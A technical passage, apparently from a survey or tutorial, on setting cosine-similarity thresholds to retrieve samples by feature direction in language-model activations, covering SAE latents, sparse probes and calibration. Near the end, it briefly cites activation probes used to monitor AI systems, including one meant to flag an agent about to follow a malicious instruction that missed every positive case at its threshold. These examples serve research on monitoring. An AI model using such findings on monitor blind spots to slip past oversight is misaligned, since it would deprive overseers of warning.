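*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the exact distribution of the cosine $z$ between two random vectors in $d$ dimensions, with density proportional to $(1 - z^2)^{(d-3)/2}$. In high dimensions this is almost a normal distribution, and over 99.7% of random pairs fall within three standard deviations of zero. In *Modularizing and Assembling Cognitive Map Learners via Hyperdimensional Computing* (2023), simulated random vectors with 1,000 coordinates have cosines with a standard deviation of 0.032, as the formula predicts, and the most extreme values reach about 0.1.

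In a large search, some samples will have unusually high cosines by chance. Among 100,000 samples that point in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, about 135 would have a cosine above 0.047 (three standard deviations) with any given feature direction, and the highest would probably exceed 0.067. Feature directions also overlap slightly with one another by chance. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests sparse autoencoders on artificial activations with known features, measures this overlap by finding each direction's largest absolute cosine with any other and averaging the results. For 65,536 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the average would be about 0.07.

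Arranging the directions carefully instead of at random barely reduces the typical cosine between them. The survey by Shi and colleagues gives a lower bound of $N(N-d)/d$ on the sum of squared cosines over all ordered pairs of distinct directions, for $N$ unit directions in $d$ dimensions. For 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine is therefore at least 0.0151, only about 3% below the 0.0156 of random directions.

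As more features become active in a sample, its similarity to each feature's direction falls toward the chance level. *Hyperdimensional Computing Provides a Programming Paradigm for Oscillatory Systems* (2023) describes the same limit in a computing scheme that represents a set of symbols by combining their vectors. As the set grows, its similarity to each member falls to the level of random symbols. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a sample with $k$ active features and one of their directions, $1/\sqrt{k}$, falls to three standard deviations of chance similarity when $k$ is about 455. The cosine between two samples that share one feature falls much faster, as $1/k$, and reaches the same level at about 21 features. Two samples with more than about 20 active features each may therefore share one without being noticeably more similar than chance, even though a feature direction can pick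 out that feature among hundreds of others.

### When a threshold can separate the samples

Interference can push an inactive feature's score up or an active feature's score down. Vompa examines whether any threshold separates active features from inactive ones. In its model, an activation is the sum of $k$ out of $N$ features with random directions, and a feature's score is the inner product of the activation with its direction. If all active features have strength 1, their scores scatter around 1 and those of inactive features around 0, both with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k/d}$. A separating threshold exists if the lowest active score is above the highest inactive one.

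Without other noise, all $N$ scores stay within $\varepsilon$ of their correct values with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

$$d \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

For example, if 16 of 65,536 features are active, about 2,100 dimensions are enough to keep every score within 0.5 of its correct value with 99% probability, so that a threshold of 0.5 separates active features from inactive ones. With 80 active features, the formula gives about 10,500. Fewer dimensions can be enough, so Vompa also estimates failure rates with a normal approximation. In simulations with 2 to 24 active features and 64 to 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials per setting, the estimates approached the measured failure rates as failures became rare.

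With 80 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the same approximation gives a standard deviation of 0.14, so the threshold of 0.5 is 3.6 standard deviations above zero. About one inactive feature in 5,800 passes the threshold. Because there are more than 65,000 inactive features, about 11 of them pass on a typical sample, along with nearly all of the 80 active ones.

These results apply to sets of features chosen independently of the random directions. Guaranteeing the result for every possible combination requires a much larger width, which grows almost in proportion to $k^2$ instead of $k$. A threshold that works on nearly all inputs can therefore fail on particular combinations whose directions reinforce one another, and repeating the measurement on the same combination won't correct the error.

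Dividing an activation by its length does not affect the separation within a sample, because the signal and the interference shrink by the same factor. Vompa confirms this with RMSNorm. But the division matters when a researcher retrieves samples for one feature, because this requires comparing scores across samples. For a sample with $k$ active features, a threshold of half the feature's strength corresponds to a cosine of $0.5/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.125 for 16 active features and 0.056 for 80. Among samples that contain the feature, a threshold of 0.125 selects nearly all of those with 16 active features but misses about four fifths of those with 80.

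### Why real similarities spread more widely

Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, which makes high cosines between unrelated samples more common. *On the distribution of cosine similarity with application to biology*, by Smith, Ortmann and colleagues (2023), derives an approximate formula for this. If centred samples have variances $\sigma_1^2, \dots, \sigma_d^2$ along their principal axes, then the variance of the cosine between two random samples is

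$$\text{Var}(\cos) \approx \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\big(\sum_j \sigma_j^2\big)^2}$$

The formula gives its minimum, $1/d$, when all the variances are equal. Suppose instead that, in 4,096 dimensions, ten directions share half of the total variance equally and the others share the rest equally. The variance of the cosine is then about 0.025, the same as for random directions in about 40 dimensions. Its standard deviation is about 0.16, ten times the value for random directions in 4,096 dimensions.

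Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest estimating the effective number of dimensions as the inverse of the variance of cosine similarities between random pairs. When they whitened their 300-dimensional word vectors, so that every dimension had equal variance, 10,000 random pairs gave an estimate of 310. In trained models, a large mean shared by the activations raises the cosines further unless the researcher subtracts it.

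The spread also depends on the feature direction. For every sample, the squared cosines with $d$ perpendicular directions add up to 1, so they average $1/d$ over those directions. Cosines are therefore larger for directions with more than their share of the variance and smaller for the others. In the example with ten dominant directions, each of the ten accounts for 5% of the squared length of a typical sample, so its cosines have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.05} = 0.22$. If the scores are normally distributed, almost a fifth of all samples pass a threshold of 0.2 on such a direction without having any special connection to it. For directions outside the ten, the standard deviation is only 0.011, so the same threshold is 18 standard deviations from zero.

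Learned dictionaries have wider spreads too. In one SAE for a layer of about 2,000 neurons, the cosines between decoder vectors had a variance of 0.002 (standard deviation 0.045), counting only latents active on more than one token in 10,000. Random directions would have a variance of 0.0005 (standard deviation 0.022). The measured variance is what random directions would have in 500 dimensions. This may be because features that often occur together, such as Christmas and December, have related directions, but the measurement doesn't show the cause. So $1/\sqrt{d}$ is only a guide to the low end of the background spread, and the scores of samples without the feature have to be measured on the model's own activations.

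### Precision and coverage at four thresholds

An invented example shows how these spreads cause errors. A researcher has 100,000 samples, of which 1,000 contain the feature. Cosines for samples without the feature are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05, about three times the chance level in 4,096 dimensions. Cosines for samples with the feature have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.08. A cosine of 0.25 corresponds to a sample with 16 equally strong features. Cosines one standard deviation above and below that mean, 0.33 and 0.17, correspond to about 9 and 35 features.

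A threshold of 0.15 is three standard deviations above the mean of the background samples, so 0.135% of those 99,000 samples pass, or 134. It is 1.25 standard deviations below the mean of the samples with the feature, so 89.4% of those pass, or 894. The other rows follow in the same way:

| Threshold | Retrieved with the feature | Retrieved without it | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
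| 0.10 | 970 | 2,252 | 97% | 30% |
| 0.15 | 894 | 134 | 89% | 87% |
| 0.20 | 734 | 3 | 73% | 99.6% |
| 0.30 | 266 | 0 | 27% | 100% |

Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.15 removes more than 2,100 false cases but loses about 75 true ones. Raising it from 0.20 to 0.30 removes three false cases but loses 468 true ones. The samples retrieved at 0.20 and at 0.30 are almost all true cases, so a researcher who looks only at those samples would see no difference between the two lists except their length.

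The near-perfect precision at 0.20 depends on the assumption of a single normal background, which related features can violate. In an earlier example, the numeral direction had a cosine of 0.6 with the date direction, so a sample with a cosine of 0.25 to the numeral direction, and no other source of overlap, has a cosine of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 with the date direction. Suppose that 990 of the background samples, or 1%, contain numerals and that their cosines with the date direction have a mean of 0.15 and the same standard deviation of 0.05. About 157 of them pass the threshold of 0.20, and precision there falls from 99.6% to 82%. At 0.15 it falls from 87% to 59%. These samples would barely change the measured mean and standard deviation of the whole background.

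### Rare and common features

Precision also depends on how common the feature is. If a fraction $p$ of the samples have the feature, and the threshold retrieves a share $C$ of these and a share $F$ of the others, then

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1 - \text{precision}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{C}{F}$$

In the main example without the numerals, $C/F$ is about 660 at a threshold of 0.15. When 1,000 of the 100,000 samples have the feature, the prior odds are 1 to 99, so the threshold selects about 6.7 samples with the feature for every one without it. When only 10 samples have the feature, the same threshold still selects about nine of them (89%), but it also selects 135 samples without it. Precision falls to 6%, although neither distribution of cosines has changed.

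| Samples with the feature | Precision at 0.10 | Precision at 0.15 | Precision at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 91% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 87% | 99.6% |
| 120 | 5% | 44% | 97% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 6% | 70% |

In an SAE with 80 of 65,536 latents active per token, the average latent is active on about 122 of 100,000 tokens, which is close to the row for 120 samples. At a threshold of 0.15, the retrieved set for a feature that common would contain more false cases than true ones.

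Fixing the false-alarm rate does not solve this. Smith and colleagues, who study how to recognise drugs with similar effects on cells, describe a standard test that sets the threshold at a quantile of the background, such as the value that 1% of unrelated pairs exceed. The test's power is the share of related pairs that pass, which corresponds to coverage. In the example above, a 1% false-alarm rate gives a threshold of 0.116 and 95% coverage. But 1% of the background is about 1,000 samples, so precision is 49% for the feature with 1,000 cases and less than 1% for the feature with 10.

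For the feature with 10 cases, raising the threshold to about 0.213 brings precision back to 87% but reduces coverage from 89% to 68%. The same threshold would miss about 6,400 of the other feature's 20,000 cases, whereas a threshold of 0.10 gives that feature 91% precision and 97% coverage. A dictionary with both common and rare features therefore needs different thresholds for them, even if their cosines have identical distributions.

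## Measuring similarity in sparse and low-dimensional spaces

A sample with many active features has a low cosine with each of their directions. One way around this is to compare samples on only a few coordinates, such as selected neurons, selected SAE latents or the axes of a small subspace. If $P$ is the projection onto a subspace that contains the feature direction $v$, then

$$\cos(Px, v) = \cos(x, v)\,\frac{\|x\|}{\|Px\|}$$

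Projection never makes a vector longer, so it can only move this cosine away from zero. In an earlier example, a vector combining a date feature of strength 5 with an unrelated, perpendicular feature of strength 12 had a cosine of 0.38 with the date direction. Projecting it onto a subspace that contains the date direction and is perpendicular to the other feature raises the cosine to 1.

Projecting activations onto fewer dimensions can remove useful information along with unrelated content. With the earlier date direction (1, 0) and numeral direction (0.6, 0.8), a date of strength 3 produces the activation (3, 0), and a numeral of strength 5 produces (3, 4). The two samples are identical if only the first coordinate is kept. In the full plane, their cosines with the date direction are 1 and 0.6, so a threshold of 0.8 separates them.

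### How k-sparse probing works

Researchers can test whether a few coordinates are enough for a given feature by training a k-sparse probe, the linear classifier with at most k nonzero weights introduced earlier. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, proposed the method for neurons, and later work applies it to SAE latents. It has four steps:

1. **Label samples with and without the feature.** The negatives matter. If a dataset for "politician" contrasts politicians' names with random tokens, the probe may settle on a neuron that detects any person. When a feature extends over several tokens, researchers often average the activations.
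2. **Select k units.** A layer of 16,384 neurons has about 134 million pairs, so researchers usually score units one at a time. A common score is the absolute difference between a unit's mean value on positive and on negative samples.
3. **Fit a classifier.** Logistic regression learns a weight for each selected unit and a bias, using only those k values.
4. **Test on new samples and repeat for other values of k.** If accuracy is already high at k = 1, a single unit is enough. If it rises slowly, the information is spread over many units.

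Scoring units one at a time has two weaknesses. Two high-scoring units may carry the same information, so Gurnee and colleagues also fit a probe on many neurons, keep those with the largest weights, refit, and repeat, going from 256 neurons down to one. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* that units with large values can also outrank more informative units with small values. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) therefore divides each unit's values by that unit's mean value when active, then ranks the units.

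Gurnee and colleagues probed neurons in the feed-forward layers of seven Pythia models of different sizes. These layers apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, so their individual coordinates are more likely to have a meaning than those of the residual stream, where we have no reason to expect features to line up with the axes.

In the middle layers, single neurons like the French ones mentioned earlier were often enough to identify broad properties of a text. Early layers used combinations of neurons. In one layer, three neurons each responded to the phrase "social security" but also to many unrelated phrases. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other observed token combination. Larger models needed fewer neurons on average, but features such as part of speech changed little with model size.

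Low accuracy at k = 1 combined with high accuracy at larger k can have different causes. A model may spread "athlete" over several neurons with mixed meanings, or it may have a separate neuron for each sport. The second case is visible in the activations, because only one of the neurons is active for any given athlete.

High accuracy at k = 1 can also be misleading. One neuron reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and coverage) above 0.95 for scientific paper titles, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were too rare among the randomly sampled negatives to lower the score.

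### Latents and neurons as coordinates

SAE latents seem well suited to this method because few are active at once and many have a readable meaning. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested them on 113 labelled datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. Its probes used 16 or 128 latents at the last token of each text and performed better with more latents.

They then tested whether adding these probes to a set of five ordinary classifiers trained on whole activations improved performance. For each dataset, they used the method that did best on validation data. They chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, but average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no average gain when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or examples were mislabelled.

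A latent may cover only some forms of a feature. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 on French translations. Latents can also pick up incidental patterns in the dataset. One latent distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it mostly detected punctuation, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop.

Tests on artificial data confirm that latents lose information. On *SynthSAEBench*, where every feature is a known direction, probes on whole activations reached a mean F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. However, latents are easier to inspect. In *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), a probe for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was less accurate on SAE latents than on raw activations, but its large weights were on only a handful of latents, while the probe on raw activations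 had small weights spread over thousands of coordinates.

Comparisons between SAEs also depend on the datasets and on k. The SAEs introduced in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) clearly beat their baselines on the probing tasks of SAEBench, a standard test suite, but only marginally on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reran both tests on one SAE with five random seeds:

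| Test | Accuracy, k = 1 | Accuracy, k = 5 | Smallest reliable difference, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.852 | 0.035 |
| 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.800 | 0.004 |

By this standard, the 14.6-point gain that Naihin and Stambler reported for cosine-based scoring is too large to be evaluation noise, although it came from one training run. Smaller gains are harder to interpret. When Chanin compared four similar SAE variants on SAEBench, their rankings at k = 1 and k = 10 had a correlation of −0.4, so variants that ranked higher with one latent tended to rank lower with ten.

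Good probing accuracy doesn't require a fully learned dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose encoder or decoder vectors stayed at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.69 in sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. One possible reason is that the probe's latents are selected from 73,728 in Gemma-2-2B, and some of those will correlate with almost any label. A k-sparse probe can therefore show that some latents are useful for retrieving a labelled feature, but not that the SAE learned that feature.

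Neurons may be a better basis than is often assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the units that make Llama-3.1-8B choose the right verb form after a singular or plural subject. About 200 feed-forward neurons preserved this behaviour almost completely when the researchers replaced all the others with their average values. When they used the coordinates of the layer's output instead, they needed sets about 100 times larger. This is evidence about what causes a behaviour, not about retrieving samples, but it shows how much the choice of axes matters for a sparse comparison.

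### Half-spaces and cones

A linear probe and a cosine threshold select differently shaped regions. A probe with weights $w$ and bias $b$ selects every activation $x$ for which $w \cdot x + b \geq 0$. These activations form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A cosine threshold selects every activation within a fixed angle of the feature direction, which gives a cone with its tip at the origin.

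Suppose the date direction is (1, 0), the probe requires a first coordinate of at least 3, and the cosine threshold is 0.5. The activation (4, 12) contains a date feature of strength 4 and unrelated content of strength 12 in the perpendicular direction. The probe selects it because 4 is more than 3. The cosine threshold rejects it because its cosine with the date direction is only $4/\sqrt{160} \approx 0.32$. Perpendicular content can lower a sample's cosine below the threshold, but it never affects the probe's decision because it doesn't change the first coordinate.

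The probe and the cosine threshold become equivalent if the researcher first scales all activations to the same length $L$. The probe's condition is then $\cos(x, w) \geq -b/(L\|w\|)$. So a probe trained on normalised activations is a cosine threshold with a direction and cutoff learned from labelled data.

Some cosine-based classifiers compare each sample with two directions. Tyagi and Heimersheim score a sample by its cosine with the average positive activation $\bar a^+$ minus its cosine with the average negative one $\bar a^-$. This too selects a cone, because

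$$\cos(x, \bar a^+) - \cos(x, \bar a^-) = \|u\|\cos(x, u), \qquad u = \frac{\bar a^+}{\|\bar a^+\|} - \frac{\bar a^-}{\|\bar a^-\|}$$

The subtraction cancels much of what positive and negative samples have in common, so it has an effect similar to centring.

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs differ in the regions of activation space where their latents are active. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that a ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on a half-space, while a TopK latent is active on a union of flat-sided cones. Without biases, doubling an activation doubles every latent's score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the latents that TopK selects depend only on the activation's direction. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that ReLU and JumpReLU suit features that a flat boundary can separate from the rest, and TopK suits features that differ in angle.

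A single half-space cannot isolate a feature when other features surround it on several sides. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) constructs such a case with artificial data. One ReLU latent reached an F1 of 0.405, and seven together reached 0.887 because each excluded different neighbours. But for another feature, which one well-placed half-space could isolate, using three latents still raised F1 from 0.475 to 0.996. So needing several latents may reflect a poor dictionary rather than a complicated feature.

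### Chance similarity after projection

Unrelated vectors have much higher cosines in a small space, because the chance spread of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ grows as the number of dimensions falls. In three dimensions, the cosine of two random vectors is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, so a quarter of random pairs exceed 0.5. The general distribution given earlier leads to these values:

| Dimensions | Random pairs above 0.5 | Threshold that 0.135% of random pairs exceed |
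|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 0.99999 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.997 |
| 16 | 2% | 0.68 |
| 128 | About one in a billion | 0.26 |
| 4,096 | Practically none | 0.047 |

A cosine threshold of 0.5 is very strict for whole activations, but after projection to 16 dimensions it would let through 2% of unrelated samples, or 2,000 in a corpus of 100,000. These figures assume that vectors point equally often in every direction. Real activations don't, so the researcher has to remeasure the background similarity of unrelated samples in the projected space.

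Projection can also give a high cosine to samples that have almost no component in the subspace. Suppose an activation has a length of 100 and its projection onto a plane is (0.3, 0.1). The projection's cosine with the plane's first axis is 0.95, although its length is only 0.3% of the activation's. For a random vector in 4,096 dimensions, the projection onto any given plane typically has about 2% of the vector's length. A cosine threshold within a subspace therefore also needs a minimum projected length.

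SAE latents normally have zero or positive values, so two samples can't have a negative cosine, and the average cosine of random pairs isn't zero. If none of the selected latents is active on a sample, the sample becomes the zero vector, for which cosine is undefined. With only one selected latent (k = 1), any two samples on which it is active have a cosine of exactly 1, so the only useful threshold is on how strongly the latent activates.

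### Features that need several dimensions

Some features, such as the circles of days and months mentioned earlier, don't fit a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2025) calls a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. A location feature, for example, might split into independent latitude and longitude, and a dog-breed feature might split into a separate direction for each breed. Days of the week on a circle don't split this way because a day's two coordinates depend on each other.

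Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", changed the position on the circle to that of another day, and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

A cone around one day retrieves only part of such a feature. Place the seven days at equal distances around a circle centred on the origin, and suppose that a quarter of each activation's squared length lies in the plane of the circle. Cosines with the Monday direction are then:

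| Day | Angle from Monday | Cosine within the plane | Cosine of the whole activation | Share of length in the plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 51° | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | 103° | −0.22 | −0.11 | 0.50 |
| Thursday, Friday | 154° | −0.90 | −0.45 | 0.50 |

A threshold of 0.3 on whole activations retrieves three of the seven days. Lowering it to zero adds no days but lets in about half of all random samples. Averaging the seven directions doesn't help, because they cancel out.

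Real representations of the days of the week may be easier to retrieve than a perfect circle would be. Engels and colleagues found that the strongest direction of variation was usually intensity, which changed the circle's radius, so they suggest picturing the structure as a cone. If all seven days share a component along the cone's axis, that single direction could retrieve all of them, though it couldn't tell them apart.

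*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs represent manifolds only in pieces. A manifold is a curved, low-dimensional shape, such as the circle formed by the days of the week. An SAE could capture one with a small, fixed group of latents that spans its subspace, or tile it with latents that each cover one region. Bhalla and colleagues call the intermediate case dilution, where many overlapping latents are active and no small group is enough to capture the manifold.

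In one study, researchers trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and added latents one at a time to reconstruct each manifold. The reconstructions kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the manifold's dimensions, which indicates dilution. For calendar years, some latents followed the last digit and others followed the decade. A researcher who retrieves samples with a last-digit latent would get only years ending in 7, for example. Different training runs may also divide the same manifold differently.

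### Projection length as a membership score

Instead of measuring the angle to one direction, a researcher can measure how much of an activation lies in the feature's subspace:

$$r(x) = \frac{\|Px\|}{\|x\|} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2(x, u_i)}$$

where $u_1, \dots, u_m$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The score $r$ equals the highest cosine between the activation and any direction in the subspace. In the table above it is 0.50 for every day, so a threshold of 0.3 retrieves all seven.

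Random activations are only slightly more similar to a small subspace than to a single direction. For an $m$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space, their squared similarity $r^2$ averages $m/d$. In 4,096 dimensions, 0.135% of random activations have a similarity above 0.057 to a plane, compared with 0.047 for a single direction. But for a 128-dimensional subspace, a typical random activation already scores about 0.18.

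Projection length doesn't measure direction within the subspace, so it can't distinguish Monday from Thursday. Finding Mondays requires a second threshold on the angle. Projection length also drops the sign, which is harmless for a full circle, but a search for a one-dimensional feature would return samples with its opposite as well. Other features that overlap with the plane raise the score. If the circle isn't centred on the origin, the researcher should subtract its centre before measuring the angle.

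The subspace can come from labelled samples or from the decoder vectors of a group of latents. Bhalla and colleagues compared ways of recovering the shapes for days and colours, using the three best latents for each. Projecting activations onto the span of the decoder vectors worked better than using the latents' own values or their partial reconstructions. The experiment measured how well each method recovered the shape but didn't measure precision or coverage, so it supports projection length only indirectly.

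Finding the right group of latents without labels is harder. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, expecting many similar vectors to cover each circle. In Mistral 7B, a probe fitted at layer 8 in the weekday plane they found this way still changed the model's answers at layer 6, whereas a probe fitted directly to the layer 8 activations had almost no effect there. Bhalla and colleagues, however, found that decoder similarity failed to group the latents for colours, days and temperature, while measures of which latents are active together succeeded. Latents that span a plane can have perpendicular decoder vectors, so a high cosine threshold may split the group needed for the projection.

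## Setting the threshold

A threshold is valid only for the cosines on which it was set, so the researcher has to fix the preprocessing, the vector space and the feature direction first. The choice of procedure then depends mostly on whether she has labelled samples. If she does, she can count the false positives and false negatives at any threshold. Without labels, she can estimate the false positives from the scores of unrelated samples, but she can't tell how many samples with the feature the threshold misses.

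### With labelled samples

1. **Label a random part of the corpus and split it.** One half supplies the feature direction and the other half the threshold. Samples that helped to produce a direction have higher cosines with it than new samples do, so a threshold chosen on them would be too high.
2. **Compute precision and coverage at every candidate threshold.** Plotting one against the other gives the precision-recall curve.
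3. **Choose by the cost of each error.** If a false case costs $c_F$ and a missed case $c_M$, the best threshold is the one with the lowest total cost.

In the invented corpus from earlier, with 1,000 true cases among 100,000 samples, a threshold of 0.15 gives 134 false cases and 106 missed ones. This is the lowest total of the four thresholds, so 0.15 is the best choice if both errors are equally bad. If a missed case is 50 times as bad as a false one, 0.10 is best, and if a false case is ten times as bad as a missed one, 0.20 is best.

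Lowering the threshold slightly is worthwhile as long as the share of true cases among the newly admitted samples is above $c_F/(c_F + c_M)$. When $c_F = c_M$, the required share is one half, which puts the best threshold in this example at about 0.17.

Researchers who can't say how bad false positives are relative to false negatives often choose the threshold that maximises F1, which weights the two errors equally. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* sets each concept's threshold this way on validation data.

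The procedure fails when the labelled samples don't resemble the corpus or when too few of them have the feature. If 18 of 20 labelled cases pass the threshold, the measured coverage is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. For a feature that occurs in 1% of samples, finding 20 cases means labelling about 2,000 random samples. Labelling only the top of the ranked list takes less work, but it doesn't measure coverage, only precision.

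### Why a high AUROC doesn't supply a threshold

AUROC, the chance that a sample with the feature outscores one without it, depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 0.3 to every cosine leaves AUROC unchanged, but each threshold must also rise by 0.3 to select the same samples. This makes AUROC convenient for comparing classifiers across all possible thresholds, as Kantamneni and colleagues do. A retrieved set, however, depends on a single threshold, usually one with a very low false-positive rate (the share of samples without the feature that pass).

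Cosine similarity has an AUROC of 0.996 on the invented corpus. The AUROC would be the same if 10 samples had the feature instead of 1,000, but precision at a threshold of 0.15 would fall from 87% to 6%.

Real probes show a similar gap. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. Their main probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916 over six datasets, but at a false-positive rate of 1% their best probe found only 43% of the high-stakes conversations. Half the samples in these datasets were positive, so precision at that threshold would be about 98%. If only 1% of conversations were high-stakes, the same true-positive and false-positive rates would give a precision of about 30%.

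Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports a more extreme case, in which a probe that predicted whether an AI agent would carry out a malicious instruction had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of the 38 positive cases at the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm limit. Gao had decided in advance to require at least 40 positive cases and therefore treats the result as insufficiently supported, but it shows how little a high AUROC guarantees about performance among the highest-scoring samples.

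Statisticians disagree about how to plot performance on rare classes. The ROC curve, whose area is the AUROC, plots coverage against the false-positive rate. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that the ROC curve misleads readers when negatives greatly outnumber positives. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* defends it because neither axis depends on class balance, so guessing always gives an AUROC of 0.5. This independence is useful for comparing two feature directions across corpora, but it is a drawback for choosing a threshold in one corpus, because the number of false cases in the retrieved set depends on the class balance.

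### Without labels: measuring the background

A researcher without labels can still ask how high a cosine unrelated samples reach. Random vectors are the cheapest comparison. In $d$ dimensions, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* gives the exact share of random pairs whose cosine exceeds $t$ in absolute value as

$$\Pr(|\cos| > t) = I_{1-t^2}\!\left(\tfrac{d-1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

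where $I$ is the regularised incomplete beta function, which statistical software computes. Because real activations favour some directions, a threshold from this formula lets through far too many of them: *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) finds that the average cosines in transformers would be very unlikely between random vectors. An average near zero after centring is no reassurance, since *IsoScore* (2021) points out that centring produces it whatever the shape of the data. The researcher has to look at the upper tail.

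Scoring real activations against random directions is better, but it gives the spread for an average direction, and spread can differ greatly between directions. In the earlier example with ten dominant directions, cosines with each of the ten had a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.011 for the others. If the feature direction comes from labelled groups, the researcher can repeatedly shuffle the labels, recompute the direction and score held-out samples. Each shuffled direction is a difference between the means of two random groups, so it tends to point along directions in which activations vary most, as many real feature directions do.

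Another test keeps the feature direction and permutes each coordinate of the data separately across samples. This preserves coordinates with unusually large values but destroys the correlations between coordinates. Suppose the direction gives equal weight to two coordinates with the same variance and a correlation of 0.8. The true variance of the scores is 1.8 times the shuffled variance. A threshold three standard deviations above the shuffled mean is only 2.2 true standard deviations above it, so about 1.3% of background samples pass instead of 0.135%.

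Real samples that lack the feature are the best background, and for some features they are easy to collect: English text will do for a French direction. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which detects adversarial inputs to classifiers, gives a simple rule for turning them into a threshold. For an accepted false-positive rate $\alpha$ and $n$ negative samples, sort the scores from lowest to highest and take

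$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil, \qquad \tau = S_{(k)}$$

where $S_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th score. With 999 negatives and a 1% limit, the threshold is the 990th score, and a new sample passes only if it scores higher. The smallest rate that $n$ negatives can support is $1/(n+1)$; below that, the rule sets the threshold to infinity and retrieves nothing.

The rule holds the false-positive rate to $\alpha$ on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can give a worse threshold. Gao asks for more, namely 95% confidence that the rate is within the limit. If the threshold is the highest negative score, it can fall in the region that more than a share $\alpha$ of negatives exceed only when all $m$ negatives score below that region's upper limit, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. Requiring this to be at most 5% gives

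$$m \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

or 59 negatives for a 5% limit, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. In one of Gao's tests there were only 23 independent negatives, too few even for a 10% limit, so the procedure set no threshold. The negatives must be independent, and a thousand tokens from one document are not a thousand independent samples.

The effect of the accepted false-positive rate depends on the size of the corpus. A rate of 0.1% gives about 100 false positives in 100,000 tokens and 10,000 in ten million. The expected count also gives a rough estimate of precision without labels. If 400 of 100,000 tokens pass the threshold and about 100 of those are expected to be false, then about 300, or 75%, are true. This estimate is too high if the corpus contains related features that the negatives lacked, such as the version numbers in the dates example.

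When a text passes if its highest token score exceeds the threshold, the false-alarm rate rises quickly with the number of tokens. Gao calculates that ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, and 20 give 64%. At a rate of 0.1% per token, 18% of 200-token texts would pass by chance if the tokens were independent. Thresholds for texts therefore have to be set using whole-text scores rather than individual token scores.

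Calibration fails when the new data differ from the old. Thresholds that Gao set for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on test data. A milder error comes from using the whole corpus as if it were background. In the invented corpus, the top 1% of all samples starts at about 0.15, but the top 1% of the true background starts at 0.116. Treating the corpus as background therefore makes the threshold too strict, and coverage falls from 95% to 89%. (Methods that group activations without a given feature also set thresholds by percentile, but over distances between samples.)

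### Looking for a valley between two peaks

If samples with the feature form a separate group, a histogram of all scores may have two peaks, and the lowest point between them is a natural threshold. The researcher plots the scores in narrow bins, with the counts on a logarithmic scale so that a small peak stays visible. She then checks that the valley between the peaks remains when she changes the bin width or uses a different half of the data.

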